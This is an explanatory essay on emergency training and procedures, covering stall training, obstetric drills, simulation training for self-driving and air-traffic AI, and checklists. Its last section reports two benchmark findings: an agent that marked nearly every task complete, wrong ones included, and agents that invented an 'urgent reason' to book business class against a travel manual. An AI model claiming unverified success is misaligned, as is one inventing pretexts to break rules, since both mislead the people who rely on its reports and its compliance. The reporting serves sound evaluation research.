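A large jet needs several thousand feet to recover from a full stall, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Legends of the stall* (2021). Stalling one on purpose is dangerous, so flight data were scarce and most simulators could not reproduce a stall accurately. Airlines instead had pilots practise the approach to a stall, responding at the first warning. Cox writes that pilots had to recover without losing altitude, by adding power and carefully controlling the nose. Holding altitude is the wrong goal in a real stall, because the pilot has to lower the nose to recover, and the aircraft loses height. A speaker at a conference covered by the Flight Safety Foundation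 said that airlines usually ran these exercises at 5,000 to 10,000 feet, not at the altitudes where aircraft had stalled in recent accidents.

Cox had thought the exercise harmless, because he and most of his colleagues had learned to recover from real stalls in military aircraft. He changed his mind after a DC-8 cargo jet crashed in Virginia in December 1996, killing all six people on board. The crew had stalled it deliberately during a check flight. A senior manager at the company insisted on recovering with power, and the company's simulator was too crude to show that this would fail. Both pilots left the nose high as the aircraft fell. The captain had much the same background as Cox, who had been sure he knew how to recover from a stall.

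Cox considers the Colgan captain's pull on the control column consistent with the same goal of holding altitude. A speaker quoted in the FAA's *Rebuilding Stall Defenses* (2022) said the pilots never moved the column forward of neutral after the stall warning.

Aircraft manufacturers then agreed on a procedure in which pilots lower the nose first and add power only after the stall warning has stopped. The FAA published this procedure in 2012. Its later guidance, *Stall Prevention and Recovery Training* (2015), covers full stalls as well as impending ones.

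Schroeder and colleagues briefed 45 pilots from nine airlines on this procedure, then asked them to fly an approach to Washington, supposedly to get used to the simulator. At 2,100 feet, a sudden tailwind like the one in Landman's stall experiment stalled the aircraft. All the pilots recovered, but only 10 followed the whole procedure, and only 19 kept pushing the nose down until the warning stopped. One pilot said "get the nose down, get the nose down" without doing it. He rolled to 73 degrees and lost 1,700 feet, and said afterwards that he could not explain why he couldn't make himself act.

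Schroeder and colleagues conclude that airlines need to keep working to undo years of practice in the wrong procedure. But their study had no group of pilots who had never learned that procedure, and Landman's pilots also skipped steps when a stall surprised them. Old habits and surprise may both have contributed to the errors.

Cox says the reforms have "unequivocally" worked for airlines. He counts 20 stall accidents to airliners in the United States from 1996 to 2008, four in large jets and 16 in turboprops. In roughly 13 years after the Colgan crash, he finds no accident in which an airline pilot mishandled a stall, though he notes that one regional jet stalled because of ice while landing. The drop is too large to be luck, but it began too early for the new rules to explain all of it. At the earlier rate, about seven accidents would have happened between the Colgan crash and the FAA's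 rule of November 2013, and airlines had until 2019 to introduce full-stall training. Some airlines had changed their teaching sooner, and most of the pilots in Schroeder's study said their airline no longer stressed minimizing altitude loss.

### How realistic the simulator has to be

Schroeder's team also tested whether a more realistic stall simulation trains pilots better. One group of 15 trained on the simulator's existing software, in which the aircraft hardly rolled during a stall. Another used a version that Boeing had built from flight tests covering hundreds of stalls. The last group used a version based on wind-tunnel data, computer calculations and a test pilot's judgement. All 45 pilots then took a check on Boeing's version. Each group's average rating was better than 2 on the six-point scale.

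Realism therefore made little difference to how well pilots handled a stall they expected. It may matter more for an unexpected stall, but the study did not include a second surprise stall after the training. In the first one, pilots using the existing simulator software rolled less and lost less height, probably because that version was easier to control, and a simulator that is too easy to control can make a weak pilot look competent.

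Experts also disagreed about what was realistic. Nine test pilots who had stalled large aircraft tried the software. One had seen a real aircraft roll by as much as 90 degrees, while another said 10 to 15 degrees was the limit. Some thought an exaggerated roll would be negative training, and others wanted airline pilots to see the worst that could happen. Most agreed the shaking was too weak, even after the researchers had more than doubled it.

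No simulator fixed to the ground can reproduce the sustained forces of a violent manoeuvre, so pilots training in one may not realise that they are overcontrolling. One airline pilot recovering from a simulated high-altitude stall moved the controls so abruptly that the load on the aircraft swung by more than 1 g, a force equal to the aircraft's weight.

Ranaudo describes a comparison between a NASA ground simulator and a Learjet whose computers can make it fly like another aircraft. Pilots who trained on the ground first did better when they met upsets in the air, but ground training alone did not bring them to a satisfactory standard, whereas training in the Learjet did. The Learjet provides real forces, but it is expensive and few such aircraft exist, so airlines have to rely mainly on ground simulators and teach pilots about the simulators' limits.

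### Practising past the alarm

Stall training also risks negative training, because pilots practising recovery from a full stall may first have to ignore warnings that they should normally act on. Schroeder's team switched the stall warning off during this part of the exercise so that pilots would not practise ignoring it. In Landman, Mol and colleagues (2022), *Negative transfer of training*, some training experts worry that pilots who ignore alarms in the simulator will also do so in the aircraft, while others think pilots can easily tell an exercise from a real flight.

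*Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises lead to negative training?* (Landman et al., 2023) is a short account of an experiment with 40 airline pilots. Twenty pilots slowed the aircraft themselves and flew on past the early warnings until they reached a set point for recovery. The other 20 started from a paused simulation and had to act as soon as it began to move. After half an hour of training, all 40 faced an unexpected stall caused by a gust of wind.

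The pilots who had flown past alarms were no slower to begin lowering the nose, taking 2.36 seconds on average compared with 2.49 seconds in the other group. Given the spread of the results, the training is unlikely to have delayed them by more than about a fifth of a second. But they reported more time pressure (66 out of 100, compared with 53), perhaps because they had always set the pace of the stall in training.

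The pilots who had flown past alarms may also have become better at recognising a stall. In a final test, the researchers showed everyone six situations and asked which were stalls. The typical pilot in this group got all six right, while the typical pilot in the immediate-response group got five, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Four pilots in the immediate-response group, and none in the other, mistook the shaking caused by flying too fast for a stall. The Air France crew may have made the opposite mistake. The researchers call the study exploratory because they measured many things without correcting for the number of comparisons. They advise airlines to use both methods.

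The experiment cannot settle the worry about long-term habits, because the pilots were all experienced, knew the exercise was experimental, and spent only half an hour flying past alarms. Airline crews, by contrast, repeated the old stall exercise for years, and examiners passed them for holding altitude.

### Evidence from real patients

Most evidence on pilots' training comes from other simulator sessions, but some maternity emergencies are common enough for researchers to measure the results of training in real births. In shoulder dystocia, the baby's head is out but a shoulder is stuck behind the mother's pubic bone. Staff have only minutes to free the baby, and pulling too hard on the head can damage the nerves to the arm. They can use a mannequin to practise calling for help, changing the mother's position and freeing the shoulder without force.

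Tim Draycott and colleagues compared births at Southmead Hospital in Bristol before and after it introduced simulator drills for shoulder dystocia for all its maternity staff. They reported in 2008 that after the training, staff used the recommended manoeuvres much more often and a much smaller share of babies with shoulder dystocia were injured. A later follow-up found that the improvement had lasted. This is stronger evidence of transfer than better scores on a mannequin, because it covers what staff did and whether babies were injured at real births.

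A before-and-after comparison cannot show that the drills caused all the improvement. New staff, new equipment or different decisions about caesarean births could have helped in the same years. A hospital may also start training after an unusually bad period, in which case its results would probably have improved anyway.

Training can also change which cases staff record. Suppose a unit records 100 cases, in which ten babies are injured. If trained staff also start recording 100 milder cases, the injury rate falls from 10% to 5% even though the same number of babies are injured. Counting injuries per thousand births would avoid this problem. Comparing the results with those of similar hospitals that had not yet begun training would help separate the effect of the drills from other changes in care.

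### Evidence-based training in airlines

Airlines have tried to make recurrent training less predictable through evidence-based training. They use data from accidents, incidents and ordinary flights to choose what crews practise, instead of repeating a fixed list of manoeuvres. Instructors assess broad skills, such as communication and managing workload, as well as whether a pilot flew an exercise within its limits. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, published a manual for such programmes in 2013.

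The old emphasis on checking seems to have returned. Halldale's *Preparing Pilots for Pressure* (2026) reports that Michael Varney, who helped to design evidence-based training while at Airbus, argues that many programmes have shifted towards assessing pilots instead of developing them. He wants instructors to do more deliberate coaching on weaknesses found in an airline's own safety data. Varney has worked with more than 90 airlines, but he also runs a company in this field and was presenting his own alternative. Two other captains on the same conference programme planned to discuss gaps in how evidence-based training deals with demanding situations. These practitioners' criticisms are informed, but they come without figures on whether crews trained this way handle real emergencies better.

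Such figures are hard to get. Hancock and colleagues cite the airline Luxair's point that accidents have become too rare to show whether a safety course works. If an airline expects five serious events in a decade, a course that halves the risk would cut the expected number to two or three. But even if the course did nothing, the airline would have about a one in eight chance of seeing two or fewer. Hancock and colleagues suggest looking earlier in the chain of causes, at small deviations during ordinary flights. These are common enough to count, but an airline would still have to show that crews who make fewer of them also cope better in an emergency.

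## Training machines on simulated emergencies

An airline can give each crew only a few hours of emergency practice a year. Developers can give an AI system far more, because a simulation can run faster than real time and on many computers at once. NATS, Britain's main air traffic control company, has worked with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter on a simulator for AI controllers. Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, report that it runs about 50 times faster than real time for a single sector of airspace, so an eight-hour shift takes under ten minutes.

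### The training loop

Developers train a control policy, the part of a system that turns what the machine senses into an action. The simulator sets up a scenario, such as a car approaching a parked van with a pedestrian behind it. The policy chooses an action, the simulator calculates what happens next, and the policy acts again until the scenario ends. A formula scores the run, adding points for progress and subtracting them for collisions or harsh braking. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to make the actions that scored well more likely.

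Developers of driving systems often train the policy on an example instead of a score. They compute a safe path through the scenario and adjust the policy until its plan comes close to that path. This takes less computing, but the policy learns only what to do from positions on or near the example path. If it drifts from that path in use, it may not have learned how to get back.

### Average performance and worst cases

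Simulators have settings, such as tyre grip, brake delay or the moment a pedestrian steps out. If these never change, a policy can come to depend on them, so developers using domain randomization draw new settings at random for each run.

Let ξ be the settings, *p*(ξ) the distribution from which developers draw them, and θ the policy's parameters. J(θ, ξ) is the total score the policy can expect in a run with those settings:

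J(θ, ξ) = E[*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …]

Here *r*₀, *r*₁ and so on are the points at each step, and γ is a number, usually just below 1, that gives later points slightly less weight. Training then looks for the parameters with the highest average score over all the settings:

θ* = arg max E[J(θ, ξ)], with ξ drawn from *p*(ξ)

The review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) and *Domain Randomization for Robust, Affordable and Effective Closed-loop Control of Soft Robots* (2023) both define the goal this way. Developers have to choose *p*(ξ), often by hand. In *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer* (2019), Vuong, Vikram and colleagues found that this choice strongly affects how well a policy performs in the real world.

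Developers can instead train for the worst case by choosing the θ with the highest minimum score across all settings. This protects against rare settings but ignores how rare they are. It also fails if the settings include a crash that no driver could avoid, because every policy then has the same worst score.

In an adversarial search, an algorithm looks for scenarios in which the current policy fails. Developers train the policy on those failures and then search again, because the improved policy will have different weaknesses. *Lamarck's Driving School* (2026) cites one such method, Closed-loop Adversarial Training, and warns that these methods may bias training towards the worst cases.

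An example with invented scores shows what that bias can cost. Suppose that 1% of a car's journeys are on black ice, and that it can learn to drive in one of three ways:

| Way of driving | Score on dry roads | Score on ice | Average with 1% ice | Average with 50% ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 100 | 0 | 99.0 | 50 |
| Always slow | 70 | 50 | 69.8 | 60 |
| Fast on dry roads, slow on ice | 100 | 50 | 99.5 | 75 |

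A car that cannot detect ice has only the first two options. If it trains on the real mix of journeys, it learns to drive fast and scores nothing on ice. If developers make half the training journeys icy, it learns to drive slowly everywhere, as it would under worst-case training. It switches to driving slowly once more than 37.5% of the training journeys are icy. On real roads, where one journey in a hundred is icy, the slow car scores 50 points more than the fast car on that journey and 30 fewer on each of the other 99.

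If the car can detect ice, the third way of driving is best in both mixes, so the extra ice does no harm. It also makes the policy much more likely to learn to slow down on ice, because doing so adds 25 points to a fast car's average when half the journeys are icy, but only half a point in the real mix. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen and Hu, 2021) emphasises the value of memory in such policies. A car that remembers the last few seconds can detect that it slowed less than it should have when braking, and treat the road as icy.

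### A policy that brakes for everything

In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off with simulated pedestrians. They rebuilt recorded street scenes in simulation and added a vehicle that blocked the view and a pedestrian who stepped out from behind it. The pedestrian came into view 1.1 to 2 seconds before the car would hit them. They paired each scene with a copy that had the same vehicle but no pedestrian.

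The researchers trained a driving model called ReCogDrive on both kinds of scene for five rounds. After each round, they generated more scenes with the timings at which it still failed. The share of its plans that avoided a collision rose from 39% to 77%, and it almost never braked unnecessarily in the twins. After three rounds, the share was 75%, compared with about 69% when the researchers spread the same amount of training evenly or randomly across the timings.

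Without the twin scenes in training, the collision-free rate rose to 94%. But the model had mostly learned to brake whether or not there was a pedestrian, and its progress score in the twin scenes was 0.22, compared with 0.67 for the model trained on them. Another driving model had a collision-free rate of 97% before any of this training, because it hardly moved.

ReCogDrive improved mainly by slowing down before it reached the parked vehicle, as the example paths did. This was a sensible precaution, but the system still reacted poorly to the emergency itself. Its score for braking after the pedestrian appeared rose only from 0.05 to 0.19 out of 1.

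Better plans also did not always produce better driving. After training, a second model, AutoVLA, more than doubled its collision-free rate when the researchers scored single plans. But when it drove through the simulated scenes, replanning every half second, it hit the pedestrian in 75% of runs, up from 36% before the training. Two further rounds of training on the results of its own driving cut this to 12%.

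### Where the scenarios come from

Recorded driving contains very few emergencies. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that safety-critical interactions take up less than 0.03% of driving time.

One solution is to alter the recordings. *World Engine* (2026) starts with logged events in which a driving model is likely to fail, rebuilds them and generates more dangerous versions. OpenDriveLab's *World Engine* web page reports 45.5% fewer collisions in an industrial simulator and a road test of about 200 km in which no human had to take over. The road test is weak evidence about emergencies, because at an average of 40 km/h it would have lasted five hours, and 0.03% of that is about five seconds.

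Researchers can also create emergencies from recordings of ordinary driving. In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) redirect a vehicle in a recorded scene onto a collision course and compute a swerve or stop that avoids the crash. Of 1,060 attempts, 979 produced a path the redirected vehicle could drive. They selected 259 of these, kept 188 after checking the geometry and images, and used 100 for training, mixed with 100 ordinary scenes.

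They then tested two driving models on NeuroNCAP, a benchmark that places a model on a collision course in a rebuilt street and lets it keep replanning. SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 52.7% to 28.2%, while UniAD's barely changed, from 66.7% to 65.2%. SparseDrive also became less accurate in ordinary driving. Its planned position three seconds ahead was on average 1.62 metres from the human driver's, up from 0.95 metres. The SparseDrive results come from the stage of training when its closed-loop driving was best, so they probably overstate the method's benefit somewhat.

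Dashcams record many rare events, but only the view ahead. In *OpenLongTail*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) generate the missing side and rear views so that a driving model with several cameras can train on the video. They tested a model called Alpamayo R1 in simulated scenes with roadworks, cyclists, unusual vehicles and complex junctions. It crashed in 59% of the scenes at first, in 11% after training on 10,000 randomly chosen recordings, and in none after training that included the converted rare-event videos. Most of the improvement therefore came without the rare-event videos. Judging from the percentages, there were probably about 18 test scenes, so the drop from 11% to zero represents two crashes.

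Experts can also write scenarios by hand, as Garib, Kambhampaty and colleagues (2025) did in *AIRHILT* for a simulator that tests software for warning pilots and controllers of conflicts. The simulator has six families of scenarios, three around airports and three en route, with small random changes in timing and spacing. Hand-written scenarios are easy to understand and repeat, but they only cover what the experts thought of.

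### Searching for one model's weaknesses

Seyam's team compared hand-written scenarios with an adversarial search, which adjusted the steering and acceleration of one other vehicle until it was likely to hit the self-driving car. Producing realistic video for every attempt would have taken about 4,300 hours of processor time, so the researchers copied the part of the driving model that makes decisions and gave the copy the positions of nearby vehicles instead of images. This cut the search to about 30 hours. The algorithm also sorted the attacks by angle and timing to avoid finding the same one repeatedly.

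A second algorithm computed an escape path for the car. The researchers discarded the 15% of attacks in which no path would clear the other vehicle by four metres after a one-second reaction delay. This avoided the weakness of simple worst-case training, in which the policy also trains on emergencies it cannot escape. For each model, the researchers made videos of 50 of the remaining scenes and mixed them with ordinary driving.

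They also trained each model on 50 scenes of other kinds and tested all the versions on NeuroNCAP:

| Extra training scenes | SparseDrive's collision rate | DiffusionDrive's collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| The car recovers from its own drift | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Hand-written stationary and oncoming vehicles | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Attacks found against the other model | 15.7% | 30.8% |
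| Attacks found against the same model | 12.2% | 19.2% |

Each model improved most from training on attacks that exploited its own weaknesses, though training on attacks designed for the other model also helped. Attacks on DiffusionDrive were mostly vehicles cutting in, while SparseDrive also had trouble with head-on approaches and vehicles braking in front of it. The training had little effect on ordinary driving. The original models had detected the other vehicle in about 96% of their collisions, so their main problem was deciding how to respond.

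All these tests were simulated, with one attacking vehicle and no pedestrians or cyclists. The collision rates also depend on how a team runs the benchmark. Theocharous and colleagues measured a rate of 52.7% for SparseDrive before any extra training, while Seyam and colleagues measured 28.0%, so rates are comparable only within one study.

### Waymo's generated worlds

A generative world model can produce scenes that nobody has recorded. It takes a scene and an action and generates what a vehicle's sensors would record next. In February 2026, Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in American cities, announced the Waymo World Model. It builds on Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce the output of its cars' lidar, which measures distance with lasers, as well as camera images.

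Engineers can change the simulated car's own actions, for example to test whether it could safely have kept going in a recorded situation where it gave way. They can edit the layout, including the roads, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users. They can also set the weather, the time of day or an entire scene by describing it in words. The model can convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car would have sensed there.

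The scenes in the announcement include a tornado, a flooded street with floating furniture, a drive out of a fire, and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road. Others show an elephant, a lion and a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex.

Waymo says that such simulations prepare its driving system for rare situations. Its announcement shows simulated scenes but does not measure whether they improve the cars' driving in real rare events. A simulated flooded street can look convincing even if the car grips the road better than a real car would. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that the announcement contains no benchmark results or independent evaluations.

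Training on generated scenes has measurably helped with the narrower task of recognising objects. In *M4World* (2026), a detection system trained on 50,000 real clips found only 1% of the tree-hauling trucks in a test. With 500 generated clips added, it found 69.7%, and its performance on ordinary objects stayed the same. However, Seyam's analysis suggests that a driving model can detect a hazard and still hit it.

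### Air traffic control

The British airspace simulator draws on records of more than 20 million flights. Two identical aircraft rarely climb or descend in the same way, so the simulator generates a range of plausible flight paths. Pepper and colleagues explain that if the aircraft always behaved identically, an AI controller could learn those exact paths and do badly with real traffic. The simulator can also delay a pilot's response or make the pilot misunderstand an instruction.

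In January and August 2025, human assessors tested AI controllers on exercises like those in trainees' first simulator exams. One controller, which worked from written rules, was unsatisfactory in all four skills in January. Its developers used those results to improve it, and in August it was satisfactory in three skills and close to a pass. This shows that realistic simulation can guide development. But the exercises tested basic skills and the improved controller was not a learning system, so the results don't show that an AI controller learned to handle emergencies.

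At the time of the paper, engineers still had to set up radio failures and losses of cabin pressure by hand, though the team planned to automate this. The published accuracy checks deal with ordinary flying, such as how Boeing 737s descend. An aircraft that has lost cabin pressure descends very differently, so accurate normal descents are weak evidence that the simulator would get an emergency descent right.

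### When the simulator is wrong

The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance when a policy trained in simulation acts in the real world. Chen and Hu define it as the difference in real-world performance between the best possible policy and the one produced by domain randomization. They prove that the gap can be small under certain conditions, even without real-world training data. But randomization helps only if the real world resembles some of the simulated settings, and the policy will learn any error that all the settings share.

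Luo and colleagues tested three versions of ReCogDrive on a track, where a dummy stepped out in front of a full-sized car. The original version passed the dummy safely in one of five runs. The version trained on example paths did so in four, partly because it was going more slowly when the dummy appeared. The version trained further on its own simulated driving did so in only two, although it had done best in simulation, passing safely 86% of the time compared with 43% for the version trained on example paths. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a difference as large as one against four about 20% of the time. The trials are still useful because they tested the emergency on a real car, and they show that choosing a version by its simulator score alone would be unsafe.

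A world model that has learned from ordinary driving can make the dangerous mistake of not predicting a crash. Recorded drives almost always end safely, because drivers resolve most conflicts in time. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tested two such models on 100 real accident videos. Each model received the camera car's path and one frame from half a second before the crash, then generated what happened next. One model produced a collision in only 9% of cases and the other in only 12%. In the remaining cases, the models often made the camera car leave its given path, kept the other vehicle at a constant distance or made it disappear.

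The researchers' own model, trained on accident videos as well as ordinary driving, produced a collision in 86% of the cases. It also generated false collisions in 8% of uneventful clips from the same collection, compared with 2% for the other two models.

These errors matter when a car uses a world model to choose its actions. The researchers recorded a dummy crossing in front of a real van driven by a person, then used each world model to choose between braking and continuing. Once the dummy had started to cross, braking was the right choice, and the model trained on accidents led to it every time. One of the ordinary models did so only 30% of the time, because it often predicted that the van would get no closer to the dummy. Waymo's model starts from video that is much more varied than road recordings, which may reduce this problem, but Waymo did not report a comparable test in its announcement.

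Reinforcement learning can make a simulator's errors worse, because the policy keeps any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour that works only in the simulator. If simulated cars always brake for a vehicle that pushes into traffic, the policy can learn to push in. Accidental patterns in the training scenes have a similar effect. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) links one driving model's behaviour to scenes in which construction zones were mostly on the right side of the road. The survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) warns that adversarial searches can also produce physically or behaviourally implausible dangers, so a better score on these scenarios may not reduce real risk.

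Airline stall training before 2009 had the same fault, because it rewarded pilots for holding altitude. In both cases, practice raises the score but makes the response to a real emergency worse, and the people running the simulator can't tell this from the score. Once developers find such an error, they can correct the simulator and retrain every copy of the policy. But the pilots in Schroeder's study still skipped steps of the new stall procedure after a briefing on it.

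## Checklists and written emergency procedures

After a briefing, a crew still has to recall the procedure in an emergency, and stress makes recall harder. A checklist puts the steps on paper or a screen so the crew doesn't have to rely on memory. It also sets the order of steps that depend on one another, and reading it aloud lets the whole team know what should come next.

Some emergencies leave no time for reading. A pilot whose cabin loses pressure at cruising altitude may have less than a minute of clear thinking left, and has to put on an oxygen mask at once. This is a memory item, a step that the crew do from memory before opening any checklist. Crews can forget memory items, which is the problem checklists are meant to solve, and some airlines and manufacturers have reduced their number, according to the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010).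 After the memory items, the crew turn to a reference checklist, which covers the fault in full and can run to several pages. A crisis checklist is shorter and lists the critical steps for one emergency, such as a cardiac arrest, for the team to read while they treat the patient.

To use an emergency checklist, a team has to recognise that something is wrong, select the right list, carry out the steps and verify that they worked. Things can go wrong at each stage. The crew of Air France flight 447 never clearly identified their stall, so a stall checklist could not have helped them. A team that misjudges the problem may choose the wrong list and follow it correctly. Pilots lose their place when other duties interrupt them or when they have to switch between lists, and the NTSB cites crews who became so absorbed in a fault that they forgot to prepare the aircraft for landing. A valve can stay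 shut after an operator has turned its switch, so somebody has to check the valve as well as the switch.

### The operating-theatre trial

Alexander Arriaga, Atul Gawande and colleagues published the best-known test of crisis checklists in 2013. Seventeen teams from one academic medical centre and two community hospitals managed 106 crises in a simulated operating theatre. The teams consisted of anaesthesia staff, nurses and surgical technologists, with someone playing the surgeon (Medical Xpress, 2013). The crises included a severe allergic reaction, air in the bloodstream, a stopped heart and malignant hyperthermia, a runaway fever that some anaesthetic drugs can cause (NEJM Clinician).

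Each team had checklists for a randomly chosen half of its crises and worked from memory in the rest, so the researchers could compare each team's performance with and without them. Teams missed 6% of the lifesaving steps with checklists and 23% without. All 17 teams did better with checklists, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists*. If the checklists had made no difference, the chance of that would have been about one in 131,000. Almost all participants (97%) said they would want the team to use the checklist if they were the patient in such a crisis.

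The trial used a mannequin, so it could count missed steps but not how many patients those steps would have saved. *Surgical crisis checklists improve performance during operating room crisis simulations* (Ho and Succi, 2013) adds that real surgeons were absent from most of the simulations because few volunteered, although most of the steps measured were the job of nurses and anaesthetists. People who volunteer for a simulation also expect a crisis, as pilots do in a check. The trial was therefore a much harder test of carrying out the steps than of recognising the crisis.

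### Why checklists stay closed

Other simulations have found similar gains. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams*, a study protocol, cites two. In one, intensive-care teams completed nine key items with a checklist and seven without. In the other, ward staff missed 10% of critical steps with a checklist and 33% without. Nearly all the earlier evidence came from simulators, so the protocol describes a study of real patients in an emergency department.

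Real crises are hard to study because they are rare. *Impact of Critical Event Checklists on Anaesthetist Performance* (Siddiqui, Ng and colleagues, 2019) gives a rate of 1.4 anaesthesia-related cardiac arrests per 10,000 children having non-cardiac procedures. An anaesthetist who treated 500 such children a year would see one about every 14 years.

One randomised trial made its simulations more realistic by running them in the clinics where the staff worked. *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions* found that checklists made no significant difference to the care that primary-care teams gave. The setting may be one reason, since the researchers point out that earlier trials took volunteers out of their workplaces. Their results also suggest that staff lacked practical skills, which a checklist can remind them to use but doesn't teach. Staff used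 the adrenaline auto-injector incorrectly in 76% of instances, and many teams struggled to ventilate the patient with a bag and mask.

Siddiqui and colleagues note that clinicians often do not use checklists consistently, even when one is in the room. Likely reasons are that the team has not agreed that it is facing a crisis, an experienced doctor feels sure of the steps, or everyone's hands are full. On a flight deck, one pilot flies while the other reads the checklist. When the captain of US Airways flight 1549 asked for the checklist, the first officer already had it out. An operating team can do the same by choosing a reader, ideally before the operation starts.

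### A checklist written for another altitude

The crew of flight 1549 opened their checklist within 20 seconds but still ran out of time. The three-page checklist covered the loss of both engines. Part 1 dealt with restarting the engines, Part 2 with what to do after a restart worked or proved impossible, and Part 3 with a forced landing or ditching. Airbus had assumed the engines would fail above 20,000 feet, where its aircraft mostly fly. The crew had about three and a half minutes between hitting the birds and reaching the river, and the three 30-second waits in Part 1 would have taken more than 40% of that time.

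The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart the engines. The birds had damaged the engines too badly to regain thrust, but nothing on the flight deck showed this. The crew finished nine of the fifteen steps in Part 1 of the checklist and none of Parts 2 and 3, according to the FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*. They never reached the ditching instructions they needed most.

The captain also started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity, immediately after the engines failed. This was the eleventh step on the checklist, so the crew would not have reached it by following the list in order. The NTSB found that starting it secured the aircraft's electrical supply and kept the flight controls' protection against stalling.

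The checklist was long partly because of an earlier improvement. Crews in previous accidents had said it was hard to jump between procedures, so in 2005 Airbus merged the ditching steps into the engine-failure list. Pilots no longer had to find a separate procedure, but they had more to read. The training was also designed for engine failure at high altitude. US Airways began its simulator exercise at 25,000 feet, and one engine always restarted, so the pilots never practised what to do if neither engine restarted.

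One solution is a "gate", an if-then line that sends the crew to the part they need. In the NTSB's example, pilots below 3,000 feet go straight to step 27. The NTSB also recommended a separate checklist for losing both engines at low altitude, and design guidelines that cover the order of critical steps and the time a checklist takes to complete. A checklist can take longer than the crew has. When fire broke out on Swissair flight 111 in 1998, the smoke checklist would have taken 20 to 30 minutes, but the aircraft crashed about 20 minutes after the crew detected the problem.

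### Three Mile Island and procedures based on symptoms

To choose the right emergency checklist, a crew must know what has failed. The operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania did not know this during the accident of 28 March 1979. At 4 a.m., the plant lost the main supply of water that carries heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The reactor shut down automatically and backup pumps started, but valves left closed after maintenance blocked their flow. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened and then stuck open.

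At Three Mile Island in 1979, cooling water escaped through a valve that had stuck open for more than two hours. Meanwhile, a gauge showed a high water level in one part of the cooling circuit, and the operators concluded that the circuit was too full. They cut back the emergency water supply, and part of the core melted. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that mechanical malfunctions had started the accident and human errors had made it much worse.

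The plant's emergency procedures were event-based, with separate ones for events such as a loss of feedwater or a small leak, so operators had to diagnose the event before they could choose a procedure. samsinn-wikis' *Operating experience*, an unofficial guide to reactor procedures, explains that the accident showed operators might not be able to do this while conditions were changing. The procedures also had gaps in coverage. Pacific Northwest Labs' *Guidelines for preparing emergency procedures for nuclear power plants* refers to a need to cover less severe but more likely emergencies, which earlier procedures had neglected.

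American plants then adopted symptom-based procedures. These have operators check the conditions that keep the reactor safe: the chain reaction has stopped, water is cooling the core, the heat has somewhere to go, and the barriers against leaks are intact. If any of these conditions fail, operators take the steps to restore them, starting with the most urgent, and can look for the cause later.

At Three Mile Island, the temperature and pressure of the water would have shown that it was close to boiling. Operators following a symptom-based procedure would have kept pumping water in, which would have been right whether the water was escaping through a stuck valve or a broken pipe. The method helps when nobody knows what has failed because the plant has only a handful of safety functions to protect, and many different failures threaten the same one. Pilots can likewise follow the airline procedure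 for unreliable airspeed without first finding out why the readings are wrong.

Operators still need working instruments and have to read the symptoms correctly. A general response can also be slower than one designed for a known fault, so plants keep procedures for specific events, which operators use once they have identified the event. It is hard to say how much the change has improved safety, because plants were making several improvements in the same period. The NRC (1982) addressed the new procedures together with reviews of control-room design and new displays of the plant's safety status.

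### Language models with written procedures

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, such as a database search or a booking system. Researchers have tested how well agents follow written procedures, but mostly on office tasks, which lack the time pressure of an emergency.

The first version of *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of how well AI agents follow procedures, reported average success rates of 27% for one agent design and 48% for another. The later version (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026) has 2,411 tasks, with procedures for jobs such as registering patients and inspecting aircraft. The best agent, which used Claude 4 Opus, got 72% of tasks right on average. The highest score by any agent was 100% on registering patients, but only 58% on checking the identity of a business.

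The Claude 4 Opus agent failed to verify its work, marking almost every task as complete, including the quarter or more it got wrong. In a video-labelling procedure, another agent's success rate fell from 37% with only the six tools it needed to 21% when the researchers added 20 it didn't need. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) found that the benchmark accepts some incorrect runs because it does not check the details an agent enters into a tool, so the true success rates may be lower.

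Anand and colleagues also measured consistency, the main thing a checklist is meant to provide. They ran each task five times and counted it as passed only if the agent followed the manual every time. An agent with an independent 90% chance of complying on each run would pass about 59% of tasks. Across four manuals, GPT-5.4 mini passed 21% to 62% of tasks and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 23% to 64%. Agents working from a travel manual often invented an "urgent reason" to book business class.

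The researchers then added a checker that translates the manual into formal rules once and compares every proposed action with them. It blocks actions that break a rule and identifies a step that is due. With the checker, GPT-5.4 mini's score on an airline manual rose from 34% to 61%, but Haiku 4.5's score on a retail manual rose only from 23% to 26%. The checker works much like a colleague who reads the list aloud and stops the team from skipping a line. If the translation is wrong, however, the checker can enforce the mistake.

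Written steps therefore help agents as well as people, and software can make agents follow them more consistently. But in these tests the researchers supplied the right manual. In actual use, an agent may have to find it. The agent must also recognize when even a simple rule applies. Waymo's rule for dark traffic signals, for example, is useful only if the car can detect that a signal is dark.

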